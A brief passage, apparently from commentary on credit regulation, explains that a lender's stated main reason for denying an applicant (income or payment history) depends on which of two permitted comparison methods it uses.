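The lender would tell the applicant that the main problem was income if it used the first comparison, and payment history if it used the second. The commentary permits either method.
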